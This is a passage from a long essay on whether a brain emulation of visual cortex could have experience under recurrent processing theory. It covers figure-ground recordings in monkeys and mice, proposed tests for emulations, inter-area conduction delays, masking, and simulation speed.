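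- Those loops are also where it typically occurs, and exceptions arise only when something else can get loops started.

A state is actionable, in Kozuch's sense, if other parts of the cognitive system can use it as a sign that something is present. It is stable if it remains usable despite disturbances such as an overlapping object or a magnetic pulse. He argues that these conditions amount to requiring a real representation, which most philosophers would require of a visual experience anyway. He leaves it to later research to specify what "in the right way" means, and recognises that defenders might use the phrase to escape any counterexample.

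The revision accounts for the verniers and the cases of vision without V1, but it has two drawbacks. First, actionability is close to access. Kozuch requires only that other systems could use the content, while Dehaene requires that the brain actually broadcast it, so they still disagree about the unreported squares. They disagree less than Dehaene and Lamme do, however, because Lamme's theory has no such requirement. Second, if V1 is not essential, loops in other regions might produce experiences too. Kozuch accepts that his theory seems to imply some kind of experience from loops between prefrontal and high-level visual areas, perhaps a conscious judgement about how reliable one's perception is.

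An emulation would need more than feedback to meet Kozuch's conditions. He suggests that stability might consist in synchronised firing, stronger coupling between areas, or an attractor, which is a pattern of activity that a network returns to after a small disturbance. A model of V1 and MT could send signals in both directions but never settle into such a pattern, for instance if its feedback were too weak or arrived at the wrong time. That model might be conscious under Lamme's original theory, but it would not be under Kozuch's.

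## Which recordings reveal recurrent processing, and could they validate an emulation?

Figure-ground modulation, a V1 neuron's later, stronger response to lines that belong to a figure, is the recorded signal most closely tied to recurrent processing. If an emulated visual cortex produced this signal, and lost it under the same conditions as a living brain, its recurrent loops would probably function similarly to the brain's. Passing these tests would still be weak evidence of experience, because much simpler programs could pass most of them.

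### Measuring the signal

Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques while they watched a screen of short slanted lines or moving dots. Inside one square region, the lines slanted differently or the dots moved in a different direction, so the square stood out as a figure. The monkeys had learned to move their eyes to it.

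A fair comparison needs the same lines each time in a V1 neuron's receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which it responds. In one display, a square of left-leaning lines covers the receptive field and right-leaning lines fill the rest of the screen. In another, left-leaning lines fill the screen and the square, now right-leaning, is somewhere else. The receptive field contains left-leaning lines in both displays, but they belong to the figure in one and to the background in the other. The experimenter repeats the pair with the slants exchanged and averages the results. If R_fig(t) and R_back(t) are the average firing rates t milliseconds after the display appears, the modulation is:

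M(t) = R_fig(t) − R_back(t)

The neuron's first spikes depend on the contents of its receptive field, so M starts near zero. It rises once signals about the rest of the picture reach the neuron. Lamme found that M rose 30 to 40 milliseconds after the neuron began to respond. Almost every cell fired more for the figure, regardless of the cell's preferred orientation or receptive field size. The extra activity was present when the receptive field lay anywhere in the square and absent when it lay just outside.

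Zipser, Lamme and Schiller (1996), in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex*, found the same effect in four macaques with figures that differed from the background in colour, brightness or depth as well as slant. The effect began 80 to 100 milliseconds after the display appeared, late enough for feedback from higher areas to cause it. It extended over a region 8 to 10 degrees across, whereas a V1 receptive field near the centre of gaze is about 1 degree wide. The effect also followed what the monkeys presumably saw when the two eyes received conflicting textures, and when one surface seemed to cover another.

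The effect is moderate. Marcus and Van Essen (2002), in *Scene segmentation and attention in primate cortical areas V1 and V2*, measured an average increase of 30 per cent in V1 and 50 per cent in V2 for figures with a different slant. A V1 neuron that fires 20 spikes a second for the background would fire about 26 for the figure. When only illusory contours defined the figure, the increases were 18 and 24 per cent.

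### Edges and interiors

A figure's edge and its interior produce separate signals. The review *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes recordings of V1 neurons by Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema. The neurons distinguished slants about 40 milliseconds after the display appeared, the edges of a square at about 80 milliseconds, and the square's whole surface at about 120 milliseconds.

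Poort and colleagues (2012), in *The role of attention in figure-ground segregation in areas V1 and V4*, studied monkeys that either looked towards a figure or ignored it. The signal at the figure's edges came early and depended little on attention, while the signal in its interior came later and was stronger with attention. When the figure mattered to the task, V1 activity also predicted when and where the monkey would move its eyes. In their model, local computations on the incoming activity produce the edge signal, and feedback produces the interior signal.

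Extra firing in the interior of a figure is better evidence of feedback than extra firing at its edges. Nearby neurons that prefer the same slant tend to inhibit each other, so a neuron at an edge fires more because fewer of these neighbours are active. In the middle of a large figure, a neuron has the same immediate surroundings as it would in the middle of the background, so interactions between near neighbours can't produce a difference between the two.

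Researchers disagree about whether V1 carries much of a signal for a figure's interior. Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider (2001), in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex of macaques*, found that 98 of 102 V1 neurons responded no differently to a large figure than to a uniform texture. Many responded more strongly to edges, but only when the edges were within or close to the receptive field. Rewarding the animal for detecting the figure did not change this limit.

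Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding for figure-ground texture segregation in macaque V1 and V4*, tried to resolve the conflict by imaging large numbers of neurons at once, including 1,983 in V1 that responded selectively to slant. On average, these responded most to the figure's border, and no more to its centre than to the background. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell figure from background using patterns of activity across many neurons. It needed 49 patterns from V1 to reach 75 per cent accuracy, but only 13 from V4. V1 does seem to contain the information, but in a scattered form that can't be seen in the average response.

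They measured activity between half a second and one second after the display appeared, and the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, so they could have missed a brief signal at 100 milliseconds. That doesn't explain the earlier negative result, and the dispute remains open. If Rossi and colleagues are right, an emulation test that required a strong interior signal from every V1 neuron would fail most V1 neurons in a healthy monkey. A fair test should also include V4 and patterns across many neurons.

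A test of an emulation should also allow for decreases in activity. In *Characterizing figure-ground response modulation in human visual cortex*, Olsson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) scanned 27 people and found that about half of the responsive points in V1, V2 and V3 became more active when a figure was present, while the other half became less active. Averaging across all the points could hide a large effect.

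### What removes the late signal

In 1998 Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse reported that anaesthesia abolished figure-ground modulation in monkey V1, although the neurons still responded selectively to orientation. In 2002 they reported that when a mask followed the figure closely enough to make the figure invisible, this late modulation disappeared but the early response survived. The 2002 study is the single-neuron counterpart of the masking experiment on people by Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme.

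The anaesthesia result is less general than the masking result. Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018), in *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity*, point out that V1 in anaesthetised mice still responded more to a figure than to its background, though in somewhat different cortical layers than in awake monkeys. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, cite recordings of feedback between visual areas in anaesthetised animals. So anaesthesia may stop the loops from separating figure from background without stopping all the signals in them.

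Surgery gives more direct evidence about feedback. After higher visual areas were removed in monkeys, V1 neurons still distinguished slants and edges but lacked the interior signal. Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010), in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, add that the surgery spared V2, the largest source of feedback to V1, and that the monkeys could still detect textured figures despite worse figure-ground perception.

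Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, used a much more precise method. Mice saw a striped figure on the left or right of a screen and licked a spout on the same side for a reward. The researchers used light-sensitive proteins to switch V1 off at different delays after the picture appeared. A long enough delay leaves the first response intact and removes only what follows. The mice needed this later phase of V1 activity to tell figure from background. Silencing higher visual areas also reduced the modulation in V1, which links the late signal to feedback. Laser light in the cortex did not affect accuracy in mice that lacked the protein, according to the reply to reviewers of *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice*, so the light itself was not the cause.

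The experiment also identified part of the circuit. Figures increased the activity of one class of inhibitory neuron, the VIP cells, and reduced that of another, the somatostatin cells. This left the pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, more active. When the researchers silenced the VIP cells, the figure-ground signal shrank. An emulation could be checked against this result only if it modeled these cell types separately instead of using one kind of unit per area.

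Late V1 activity matters less in easier tasks. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* (2018) found that mice could make a simpler visual discrimination from the earliest cortical activity. *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2021) found in 60 people that the need for recurrence depends on whether an object has to be separated from a complex background. Correctly naming isolated objects is therefore very little evidence that an emulation has preserved recurrent processing.

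The mice reported figures by licking, so the experiment shows only that they need late V1 activity to use the figure. Lamme would infer that they also need this activity to see the figure, but Dehaene might not.

### Five tests for an emulated visual cortex

A laboratory could test the emulation against these experiments by showing it the displays the animals saw and comparing its simulated neurons' activity with the recordings.

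| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Early response | V1 neurons distinguish slants from their first spikes, with no difference yet between figure and background | No preference among slants, or a full figure signal in the first spikes |
| Late modulation | Some tens of milliseconds later, V1 marks the figure's edges and then its interior, and V4 separates figure from background more clearly | Neither area ever marks the interior |
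| Feedback cut | The interior signal disappears or shrinks greatly, while responses to slants and edges survive | The interior signal is unchanged |
| Mask | A mask soon after the figure removes the late signal and spares the early response, and a long enough delay restores the signal | The late signal survives every mask, or depends on the mask's timing in a very different way from the animals' |
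| No attention | The edge signal persists, along with a possibly weaker interior signal | The whole late signal disappears |

Individual animals vary a good deal, so an emulation could reasonably pass if it differs from the recorded animals no more than they differ from one another. The recordings must also come from the species being emulated. Mice, for instance, are poor at detecting some figures that monkeys detect easily. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice struggled when a figure differed from its background only in its direction of motion, and that they memorised particular textures instead. A good mouse emulation should have the same difficulty.

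The feedback test is easier to do well in a computer than in an animal, because a programmer can set every feedback weight to zero and leave everything else alone, whereas a surgeon who removes an area also removes its other connections. Even so, if the figure signal vanished along with the feedback, V1 might just have become less responsive. Feedback evidently supplies general excitation as well as information about figures, since Wyatte and colleagues describe an experiment in which cooling area MT in monkeys made V1, V2 and V3 respond much more weakly to moving bars, especially faint ones.

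A better test would replace the feedback with feedback recorded during a trial with a different picture. V1 would then receive about the usual amount of excitation but the wrong content. The interior signal should disappear or move to where the other picture had its figure. If it stayed in the right place, something other than feedback must have produced it.

Wyatte and colleagues have already done something like the masking test with a computer model of object recognition. In their experiment with people, a mask shown 100 milliseconds after a picture had little effect on recognition when the object was clear, but greatly impaired it when the object was faint or heavily covered. In a version of the model with feedback between neighbouring layers, responses to covered objects grew stronger over time, and a mask interrupted this growth. In versions without feedback, the responses levelled off.

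The attention test matters because Lamme places experience at stage 3, where loops form without attention. There is fairly good evidence that the signal survives without attention. Marcus and Van Essen found it in monkeys that were attending elsewhere, and attention made no difference to its strength in V1. Wyatte and colleagues estimate that attention-related signals reach early visual areas no sooner than 150 to 170 milliseconds after a stimulus, which is too late to start a modulation that begins at 80 to 100 milliseconds. But attention can strengthen the modulation. In *Attention enhances figure-ground segmentation signals in visual cortex* (2026), Epstein, Olsson and colleagues report that attention enlarged both the increases and the decreases in human visual cortex.

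An emulation of visual cortex without frontal or parietal areas would receive no such signals. Its results should therefore resemble those from an animal that is ignoring the figure, and a weak interior signal would not be a reason to fail it.

Anaesthesia makes a poor sixth test. The laboratory would need a model of how the drug acts on each kind of cell, and the emulation could fail the test simply because that model was wrong.

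### Passing without the right loops

Supèr and colleagues built a spiking model that separates figures from background without feedback or horizontal connections. It has three layers, each containing two 64-by-64 grids of neurons, one for the slant of the figure's lines and one for the slant of the background's. Each second-layer neuron is excited by the neuron at the same position in the corresponding first-layer grid and inhibited by every active neuron in that grid. A figure 16 neurons wide and 16 high activates 256 neurons in its grid, while the background activates the remaining 3,840 positions in the other. The background neurons in the second layer therefore receive about fifteen times as much inhibition, which is enough to silence them while the figure neurons keep firing.

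This undermines the assumption that a figure signal always requires recurrence. But the model would do badly on the battery, because its figure signal appears about 5 milliseconds after the input begins, at the edge and the centre simultaneously. Supèr and colleagues reply that some biological figure signals begin only 10 to 20 milliseconds after the first response, and that their model skips the time a brain spends detecting slants. That narrows the timing gap, but it doesn't explain why damage to higher areas in monkeys removes the interior signal and spares the edge signal.

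A programmer could fix the timing by adding a delay, and could probably imitate the effect of a mask too. But the model would still fail the feedback test, because a model of this kind has no feedback to cut. Anyone who can read the program can see that without running the test. Neuroscientists use figure-ground modulation to infer loops they can't observe directly, but the builders of an emulation already know which neurons connect to which. They need the recordings to find out whether the loops contribute anything, since even thousands of feedback connections can have almost no effect on a network's activity.

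Builders might also fit the emulation to the same recordings they later use to test it. Suitable data from mice are public, and *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* has already used them in a modelling study. A flexible network with enough adjustable connections can learn to produce a late signal in response to textured squares without doing anything else that a visual cortex does. Builders can avoid this problem by keeping some experiments out of the fitting. A good candidate is the experiment in *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1* where the receptive field contained only part of a plain grey disc. V1 neurons still responded, after a delay, and most strongly when the disc looked like an object in front of the background rather than a hole in it. The experiments by Zipser and colleagues with conflicting textures and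 overlapping surfaces would also be suitable. An emulation fitted only to ordinary textured squares would have to work like a visual cortex to reproduce these results.

### Signals from the human scalp

Most of these recordings come from monkeys and mice, because researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's brain. Scalp recordings provide some of the missing human evidence. *Different patterns of foreground and background processing contribute to texture segregation* notes that subtracting the response to a uniform texture from the response to a texture with a figure leaves a negative deflection at the back of the head at about 160 to 225 milliseconds. Researchers find a similar deflection, the visual awareness negativity, usually at around 200 milliseconds, when they compare trials on which people say they saw a stimulus with trials on which they say they didn't.

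These signals would add a little to the battery. They could show whether an emulation of human cortex has roughly human timing, and the awareness negativity is directly connected to what people say they see. But each electrode picks up the summed activity of very many neurons, and Wyatte and colleagues point out that such methods can't distinguish feedback to V1 from feedback to the areas next to it. Many different patterns of activity in an emulation could produce the same deflection. Measuring the awareness negativity also requires sorting trials by what subjects report seeing, and an emulation of visual cortex alone couldn't provide those reports.

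### From the signal to an experience

Suppose an emulation passes all five tests, including on displays that its builders had never used. On the neural reading, this shows only that the emulation is an accurate model. The result counts for more on the other two readings. However, the model by Poort and colleagues detects edges locally and fills in the interior through feedback, so it would presumably pass much of the battery too, and few people would say that it sees a square.

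Someone who thinks recurrence is sufficient for experience could accept that conclusion or add another condition. Perceptual organisation, the most likely candidate for Lamme's missing ingredient, won't exclude the small model, because separating a figure from its background is a clear case of it. The condition would have to be something like the ability to organise whole natural scenes, or the stability that Kozuch requires, and the battery measures neither.

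The late response can also occur without a report in living animals, as it did when the cautious monkeys did not report figures that still evoked it in V1. Recording from V1 again cannot settle whether those monkeys saw the figures, and the same would be true of an emulation.

Failures would be easier to interpret, at least for someone who accepts that recurrence is necessary for consciousness. If cutting the feedback changed nothing in V1, V4 or any other visual area, across many kinds of picture, the emulation would be processing pictures in a feedforward sweep, which Lamme considers unconscious, unless its horizontal connections supplied the recurrence. A missing interior signal in V1 alone would prove much less, since it may be missing from most V1 neurons in monkeys that see normally.

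## How accurately must an emulation reproduce the delays between cortical areas?

An emulation could contain every feedback connection in a visual cortex and still deliver the signals at the wrong times. Under recurrent processing theory, errors of a few milliseconds probably wouldn't matter, because the onset of recurrent processing varies by far more than that in a living brain. Larger errors could matter a lot, especially if they changed some delays and not others. Feedback might then arrive after the activity it normally acts on has faded, or it might make the network oscillate when it should settle.

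### Where the delay comes from

A spike has to travel along the sending neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its output. The synapse then takes time to pass the signal on, and the receiving neuron takes time to gather enough input to reach its threshold and fire. For a single connection:

delay = L/v + s + h

Here L is the axon's length, v is its conduction speed, s is the delay at the synapse, and h is the time the receiving neuron takes to reach threshold.

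Feedforward and feedback axons conduct signals about ten times faster than horizontal axons. Girard, Hupé and Bullier (2001), in *Feedforward and Feedback Connections Between Areas V1 and V2 of the Monkey*, used electrical stimulation and measured speeds of around 3.5 metres per second for both feedforward and feedback axons. Bullier (2001), in *Integrated model of visual processing*, gives a median of 0.33 metres per second for horizontal axons in monkey V1 and cites recordings from cats that suggest about 0.1. The fast axons are thicker and have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator that most horizontal axons lack.

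V1 and V2 are neighbours, so a spike takes only 1 or 2 milliseconds to travel between them. Synapses and neurons probably account for most of the roughly 10 milliseconds per level that Lamme gives. They can be quicker, though, as Briggs and Usrey found that input from the thalamus made V1 neurons in macaques fire after about 4 milliseconds. An emulation that reproduced axon delays perfectly could still get the timing badly wrong if its neurons took too long to respond.

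In the recordings that Bullier compiled, some neurons in MT, in the neighbouring motion area MST and in the frontal eye field, which helps to direct the gaze, respond almost as early as those in V1, although anatomists place these areas much higher in the visual hierarchy. If signals passed through the hierarchy one area at a time, each area would respond about 10 milliseconds after the one below it. One reason for the early responses is that the thalamus sends V1 two streams of signals. The magnocellular stream, which is coarse and nearly colour-blind but sensitive to faint contrast, arrives about 20 milliseconds before the more detailed parvocellular stream, and MT depends almost entirely on the magnocellular stream. Signals from V1 also reach MT in about the same time as they reach V2, despite the longer distance.

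### Which loop closes first?

Suppose an axon 20 millimetres long connects V1 to another area and conducts at 3.5 metres per second. A spike takes about 6 milliseconds to travel along it. A spike takes 20 milliseconds to travel along a horizontal axon 4 millimetres long that conducts at 0.2 metres per second, a speed between the monkey and cat figures. If each neuron needs 5 milliseconds to respond, a signal can go from V1 to the other area and back in 6 + 5 + 6 = 17 milliseconds. A round trip between two V1 neurons 4 millimetres apart takes 20 + 5 + 20 = 45 milliseconds.

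The loop through the other area is faster than the horizontal loop, although its signals travel five times as far. Horizontal loops are faster only between neurons within a little over a millimetre of each other. The estimate for feedback also fits the phosphene experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh. According to Bullier, a pulse to V1 abolished the phosphene if it came 5 to 40 milliseconds after the pulse to MT, which is about when feedback from MT should be arriving and taking effect.

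Bullier argues that horizontal connections are too slow to combine distant parts of a scene, since the eyes move to a new place roughly every 200 milliseconds. He calculates that a V1 neuron representing the centre of gaze needs 60 milliseconds to signal a neuron 6 millimetres away, at the far end of its longest axons, and that this distance covers only 0.6 degrees of the visual field. The 60-millisecond figure uses the conduction speed found in cats. At the median speed in monkeys, the signal would take 18 milliseconds, which weakens his argument for short distances.

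The timing evidence for feedback is stronger for figure-ground modulation. Lamme has estimated that information must cross about 20 millimetres of visual cortex for a neuron to register whether it is responding to a figure or to the background. At the median conduction speed in monkeys, signals would take 60 milliseconds to travel that far along a chain of horizontal axons, not counting delays at the neurons in between. The modulation begins only 30 to 40 milliseconds after the V1 response, which is too early for the horizontal route but leaves plenty of time for feedback.

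### Does feedback wait until the sweep is over?

In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) based the distinction between the feedforward sweep and recurrent processing partly on an analysis of how soon neurons in different areas respond. At least some feedback reaches V1 sooner than the account of the sweep as a distinct first phase might suggest.

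Hupé, James and colleagues (2001), in *Feedback connections act on the early part of the responses*, cooled MT in monkeys, which silences its neurons, while recording from V1, V2 and V3. As Bullier describes the work, responses to a moving bar fell at 118 of 168 recording sites, by about a third on average, though only 40 per cent of the 168 sites showed a statistically significant change in either direction. When the researchers pooled the affected neurons and aligned their responses by start time, the effect of cooling was already present in the first 10 milliseconds. Briefly flashed stimuli gave the same result.

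Feedback from MT must therefore reach many neurons in the lower areas by the time they begin to respond. The 17-millisecond loop in the example would be too slow for this if it had to start from the same V1 neuron. But V1 neurons respond at different times, so the earliest ones can activate MT, and MT can send signals back before the parvocellular stream has reached the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooling also strongly affected some of the earliest neurons in V1. Signals that reach MT from the thalamus without passing through V1 may explain those effects.

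Feedforward and feedback signals look easier to separate in people. *Separating feedforward and feedback dynamics…* used time–frequency resolved connectivity to study word reading. It found that between 60 and 140 milliseconds, signals from an early visual region to a higher one that handles written words greatly outweighed signals in the opposite direction. This supports a mainly feedforward phase, but measures of net flow can miss weak or local feedback.

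Some later feedback seems to skip intermediate areas on its way to V1. Donohue, Schoenfeld and Hopf (2020), in *Parallel fast and slow recurrent cortical processing mediates target and distractor selection*, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 24 people searching for a coloured letter. Activity moving down from higher areas appeared in V1 at about 235 milliseconds, before it appeared in V2 and V3 at about 260. People with stronger V1 activity on their faster trials also tended to show a larger difference in speed between fast and slow trials. This feedback served attention, and probably came well after the local loops that interest Lamme. Estimates of where a magnetic signal originates are also less certain than recordings from inside the cortex.

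Researchers cannot isolate the feedforward sweep in a living V1 by choosing a cut-off time alone, but in an emulation they can cut the feedback to see what the sweep does by itself.

### Zero, equal and tripled delays

The table uses the numbers from the worked example to show how a builder's choices would change the loops. Neurons take 5 milliseconds to respond in every row, and only the travel times along the axons differ. The last column counts how many times feedback returns to V1 within 50 milliseconds of V1's first spikes, a typical interval before a mask.

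| Travel times | Loop through another area | Loop between V1 neurons 4 mm apart | Returns within 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 17 ms | 45 ms | 2 |
| Zero | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 |
| 6 ms for every axon | 17 ms | 17 ms | 2 |
| Tripled | 41 ms | 125 ms | 1 |

Without delays, the feedforward sweep and the feedback overlap almost completely, but for some purposes this does little harm. Li, Li and Wang (2025), in *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, built a firing-rate model of 55 areas of marmoset cortex without conduction delays, then added realistic ones, based on a conduction speed of 3.5 metres per second between areas and a delay of 2 milliseconds within them. The model still reproduced the spread of signals across the cortex, and activity still faded faster in sensory areas than in frontal ones. This is unsurprising, because activity in the model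 takes 50 to 250 milliseconds to fade, much longer than the delays. The model didn't include figure-ground separation or masking, so it doesn't show whether omitting the delays would change those effects.

Fast rhythms are more sensitive to delays than slow signals are. A change of 10 milliseconds is a quarter of a cycle for a rhythm of 25 cycles per second, but it is negligible for the slow changes in blood oxygen that brain scanners measure. *Multi-modal and multi-model interrogation of large-scale functional brain networks* reports that whole-brain models match recordings of the brain's magnetic fields better when they include delays. But in one of the two kinds of model tested, delays affected the slow signals as well.

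Making all the delays equal causes a different problem. The loop through another area keeps its normal timing, but distant V1 neurons now exchange signals just as quickly, so feedback no longer arrives first. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, a review, concludes that uneven delays may shape a network's activity more than changes in its wiring pattern do. *Common-onset masking simulated with a distributed-code model* describes some early models of masking that also depend on unequal speeds, because a fast signal from the mask must catch up with a slower one from the target to inhibit it.

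Many modellers give all axons the same conduction speed and calculate each delay from length. *Human connectome topology directs cortical traveling waves and shapes frequency gradients*, for instance, divides the estimated length of each fibre by 3 metres per second. This is sensible for a model of 1,000 large regions, but a detailed emulation of visual cortex would need a better method. A uniform speed of 3 metres per second would make the delay from V1 to MT longer than the delay from V1 to V2, when the measured delays are about the same, and it would make horizontal signals roughly ten times too fast.

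Tripled delays can destabilise a loop. The two-area model from the beginning shows how, if we simplify it by treating F as a straight line and add a travel time to each connection:

τ dr₁/dt = −r₁(t) + I + w₁₄ r₄(t − d₁₄)

τ dr₄/dt = −r₄(t) + w₄₁ r₁(t − d₄₁)

Let g = w₁₄w₄₁ be the strength of the whole loop and D = d₁₄ + d₄₁ its total travel time. If the activity settles, r₁ ends up at I/(1 − g), which does not depend on the delays. The delays affect only whether and how the network reaches that value. When g is between 0 and 1, so that the areas excite each other moderately, the network settles however long the delays are.

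The result is different if the feedback mainly drives inhibitory neurons, which makes g negative. A strong inhibitory loop behaves like a shower whose hot water takes a while to arrive: each correction comes too late and overshoots. The network is on the edge of oscillating at a frequency ω that satisfies both of these conditions:

1 + ω²τ² = |g|

2 arctan(ωτ) + ωD = π

With τ at 10 milliseconds and g at −4, the limit is a total travel time of about 6 milliseconds. If a loop between V1 and V2 takes 4 milliseconds, its activity settles. Tripling the travel time to 12 milliseconds makes activity swing up and down about 20 times a second, and the swings grow until something else limits them. An emulation in that state would have plenty of recurrence, but it would fail Kozuch's requirement that the loops represent something stably.

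But according to the same review, delays can stabilise networks as well as destabilise them, and can even help distant regions fire in step. Kutchko and Fröhlich (2013), in *Emergence of Metastable State Dynamics in Interconnected Cortical Networks with Propagation Delays*, explored the opposite possibility, that slow axons between areas keep them from synchronising. Builders therefore can't predict the effect of a wrong delay from its size alone, and have to run the emulation with different delays to find out.

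### The race against the mask

If masks work by interrupting loops, slower loops should be interruptible for longer. *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) describes a spiking model of V1 and V2 that receives a target for 20 milliseconds and then a mask. Groups of neurons that represent the target excite one another, and can stay active by themselves once enough of them are firing. Feedback from V2 makes this more likely, but generally only if it arrives before the mask. In one example trial, the target's pattern became fully active in both areas when the mask came at least 80 milliseconds after the target, and almost fully active when it came at 60 milliseconds.

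Silverstein set the delay between V1 and V2 at 10 milliseconds each way, so the shortest complete loop took about 25 to 40 milliseconds. Bullier's conduction times are only 1 or 2 milliseconds. Using them would cut the loop to between 7 and 24 milliseconds, and feedback would then presumably protect the target from masks that arrive sooner. This prediction is untested, because Silverstein compared the model with and without feedback but did not vary this delay. The simulations did include one small timing change, a 3-millisecond delay in the inhibition within each area, which made targets more likely to survive masks that followed them quickly. For very brief stimuli, then, an error of a few milliseconds in a local connection might determine whether a target's loop forms.

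Builders may not be able to set the feedback delays by adjusting them until the emulation is vulnerable to masks at the same times as people are, because an emulation with the wrong delays could still match human masking perfectly if its inhibition made up for the error. In metacontrast masking, where the mask lies beside the target and does not cover it, *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* reports the strongest effect when the mask follows the target by roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds. *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* describes a model that produces similar results without feedback. In this model, the mask weakens the response to the figure and strengthens the response to the background until they are equal. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, a review, found no strong evidence that masks work by interrupting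 feedback.

### What timing does the theory itself require?

In Lamme's theory, the time at which experience begins can vary. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni, in *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, challenged theories that tie experience to a fixed time, using an experiment in which people tried to see faint letters with illusory outlines. Brain activity on trials when they saw the letter began to differ from activity on other trials at around 300 milliseconds, or around 200 when they knew which letter to expect. Lamme (2015), in *Predictive Coding Is Unconscious, so that Consciousness Happens Now*, replied that he had never claimed a fixed time. He wrote that experience comes after feedforward processing and "as soon as recurrent processing emerges". He cited evidence that recurrent signals in monkey V1 come later when the stimulus is degraded, and that their timing varies from trial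 to trial.

A shift of 100 milliseconds is far longer than a signal takes to travel between any two visual areas. If both of Melloni's conditions produce experiences, an emulation shouldn't lose its experiences just because feedback arrives 5 milliseconds late.

Lamme's answer does specify an order, but that order is easier to reproduce than it sounds. Experience cannot depend on the sweep finishing everywhere first, because feedback from MT already affects V1 while the sweep is still spreading. Within a single loop, V1 has to send a signal before it can receive the feedback that the signal causes. Any emulation whose neurons take time to respond will preserve that order, even if its axons conduct instantly.

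"As soon as" also can't refer to the first spike that returns. In monkeys, feedback from MT affects V1 almost immediately. A mask can hide a target even when it appears 50 milliseconds or more after the target. If people's brains work similarly, many masked targets have already had some feedback when the mask arrives, yet people don't see them. Lamme therefore needs the exchange to become strong enough, or to last long enough, before it produces conscious experience. His condition that recurrence be "of sufficient strength" allows for this, but he doesn't quantify it.

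It seems more important that feedback arrives while the neurons receiving it are still active. Cooling MT reduced the responses of neurons in the lower areas to a moving bar, but did not change the background firing of the few cells that fired steadily without a stimulus. Bullier concluded that feedback amplifies activity that other inputs have already started. The phosphene experiment may be an exception, because a magnetic pulse to MT produced an experience that depended on V1 even though no stimulus had activated V1. However, such a pulse is very different from ordinary feedback.

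If Bullier is right, the acceptable error in the delays depends on what the emulation is looking at. V1 remains active for as long as someone looks at the painting of the village fair, so tripled delays might only postpone the recurrent processing. But V1's response to a 20-millisecond flash could fade before the slow feedback returned. The emulation might then meet Lamme's condition for seeing the painting but not the flash.

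Lamme has also proposed that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends over space and time, and that conscious and unconscious vision may differ only in how far signals travel and how many steps they take. As Melloni pointed out in response, Lamme does not say how far is far enough. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, the 20 millimetres between two neurons is represented only as a delay in the program. If distance matters because it makes neurons combine information from many places in several steps, an emulation can keep those steps with shorter delays. But if the extent in time matters for its own sake, setting the delays to zero would remove part of what produces experience, and running the whole emulation faster might do so too.

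Lamme adds that the change from unconscious to conscious processing could be abrupt, like a phase transition, because recurrent interactions are strongly non-linear. Small errors in delay would then determine whether a few stimuli near the threshold were processed consciously, but would not affect most others. A laboratory could look for this effect by showing figures of decreasing contrast to the emulation and repeating each trial with slightly longer or shorter delays. If the late figure-ground signal changed no more than it varies between healthy monkeys, the delays would be accurate enough for that signal, though perhaps not for every other kind of loop.

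## Would an emulation run slower or faster than a brain still have experience?

If an emulation would have experiences at the brain's speed, it would probably have them at other speeds too. If a computer slows everything in the emulation by the same factor, signals still arrive in the same order and meet the same activity. Recurrent processing theory doesn't specify a speed for its loops, and experiments on people can't easily reveal one, because human brains all work at roughly the same speed. Speed matters much more once the emulation receives signals from the outside world, which doesn't slow down with it.

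### Simulated time and clock time

When a program has worked out what its neurons do over one second, one second of simulated time has passed, however long the computer took. The time the computer took is clock time. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define the real-time factor as the ratio of the two:

q = T_wall / T_model

Here T_wall is clock time and T_model is simulated time. A factor of 30 means each simulated second takes 30 seconds to compute. A factor of 0.05 means the simulation runs 20 times faster than a brain.

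Large simulations are slow. A 2025 model of the whole mouse cortex took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, GeekWire reported. Anton Arkhipov, one of its builders, said that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) found that a simpler model of 32 vision-related areas in the macaque ran about 15 times slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that a network on the scale of the human brain ran 65 times slower than real time.

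Simulations of small circuits can now run much faster than tissue. Many laboratories compare their machines by running the same model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, which contains about 77,000 neurons. Senk and colleagues' table includes a 2018 run 20 times slower than real time and a 2023 run 20 times faster. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record, 22.7 times faster than real time, in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*.

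### Slowing every event equally

Suppose feedback takes 100 milliseconds to return to V1, and V1 neurons respond to a picture for 200 milliseconds. In an emulation with a real-time factor of 30, the feedback takes 3 seconds of clock time and the response lasts 6 seconds, so the feedback still arrives halfway through the response. A mask that follows the picture by 50 simulated milliseconds comes 1.5 seconds after it in clock time, still before the feedback.

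The same holds for every event in the two-area model. With a delay d₁₄ on the feedback connection, the equation for V1 is:

τ dr₁/dt = −r₁(t) + F(I(t) + w₁₄ r₄(t − d₁₄))

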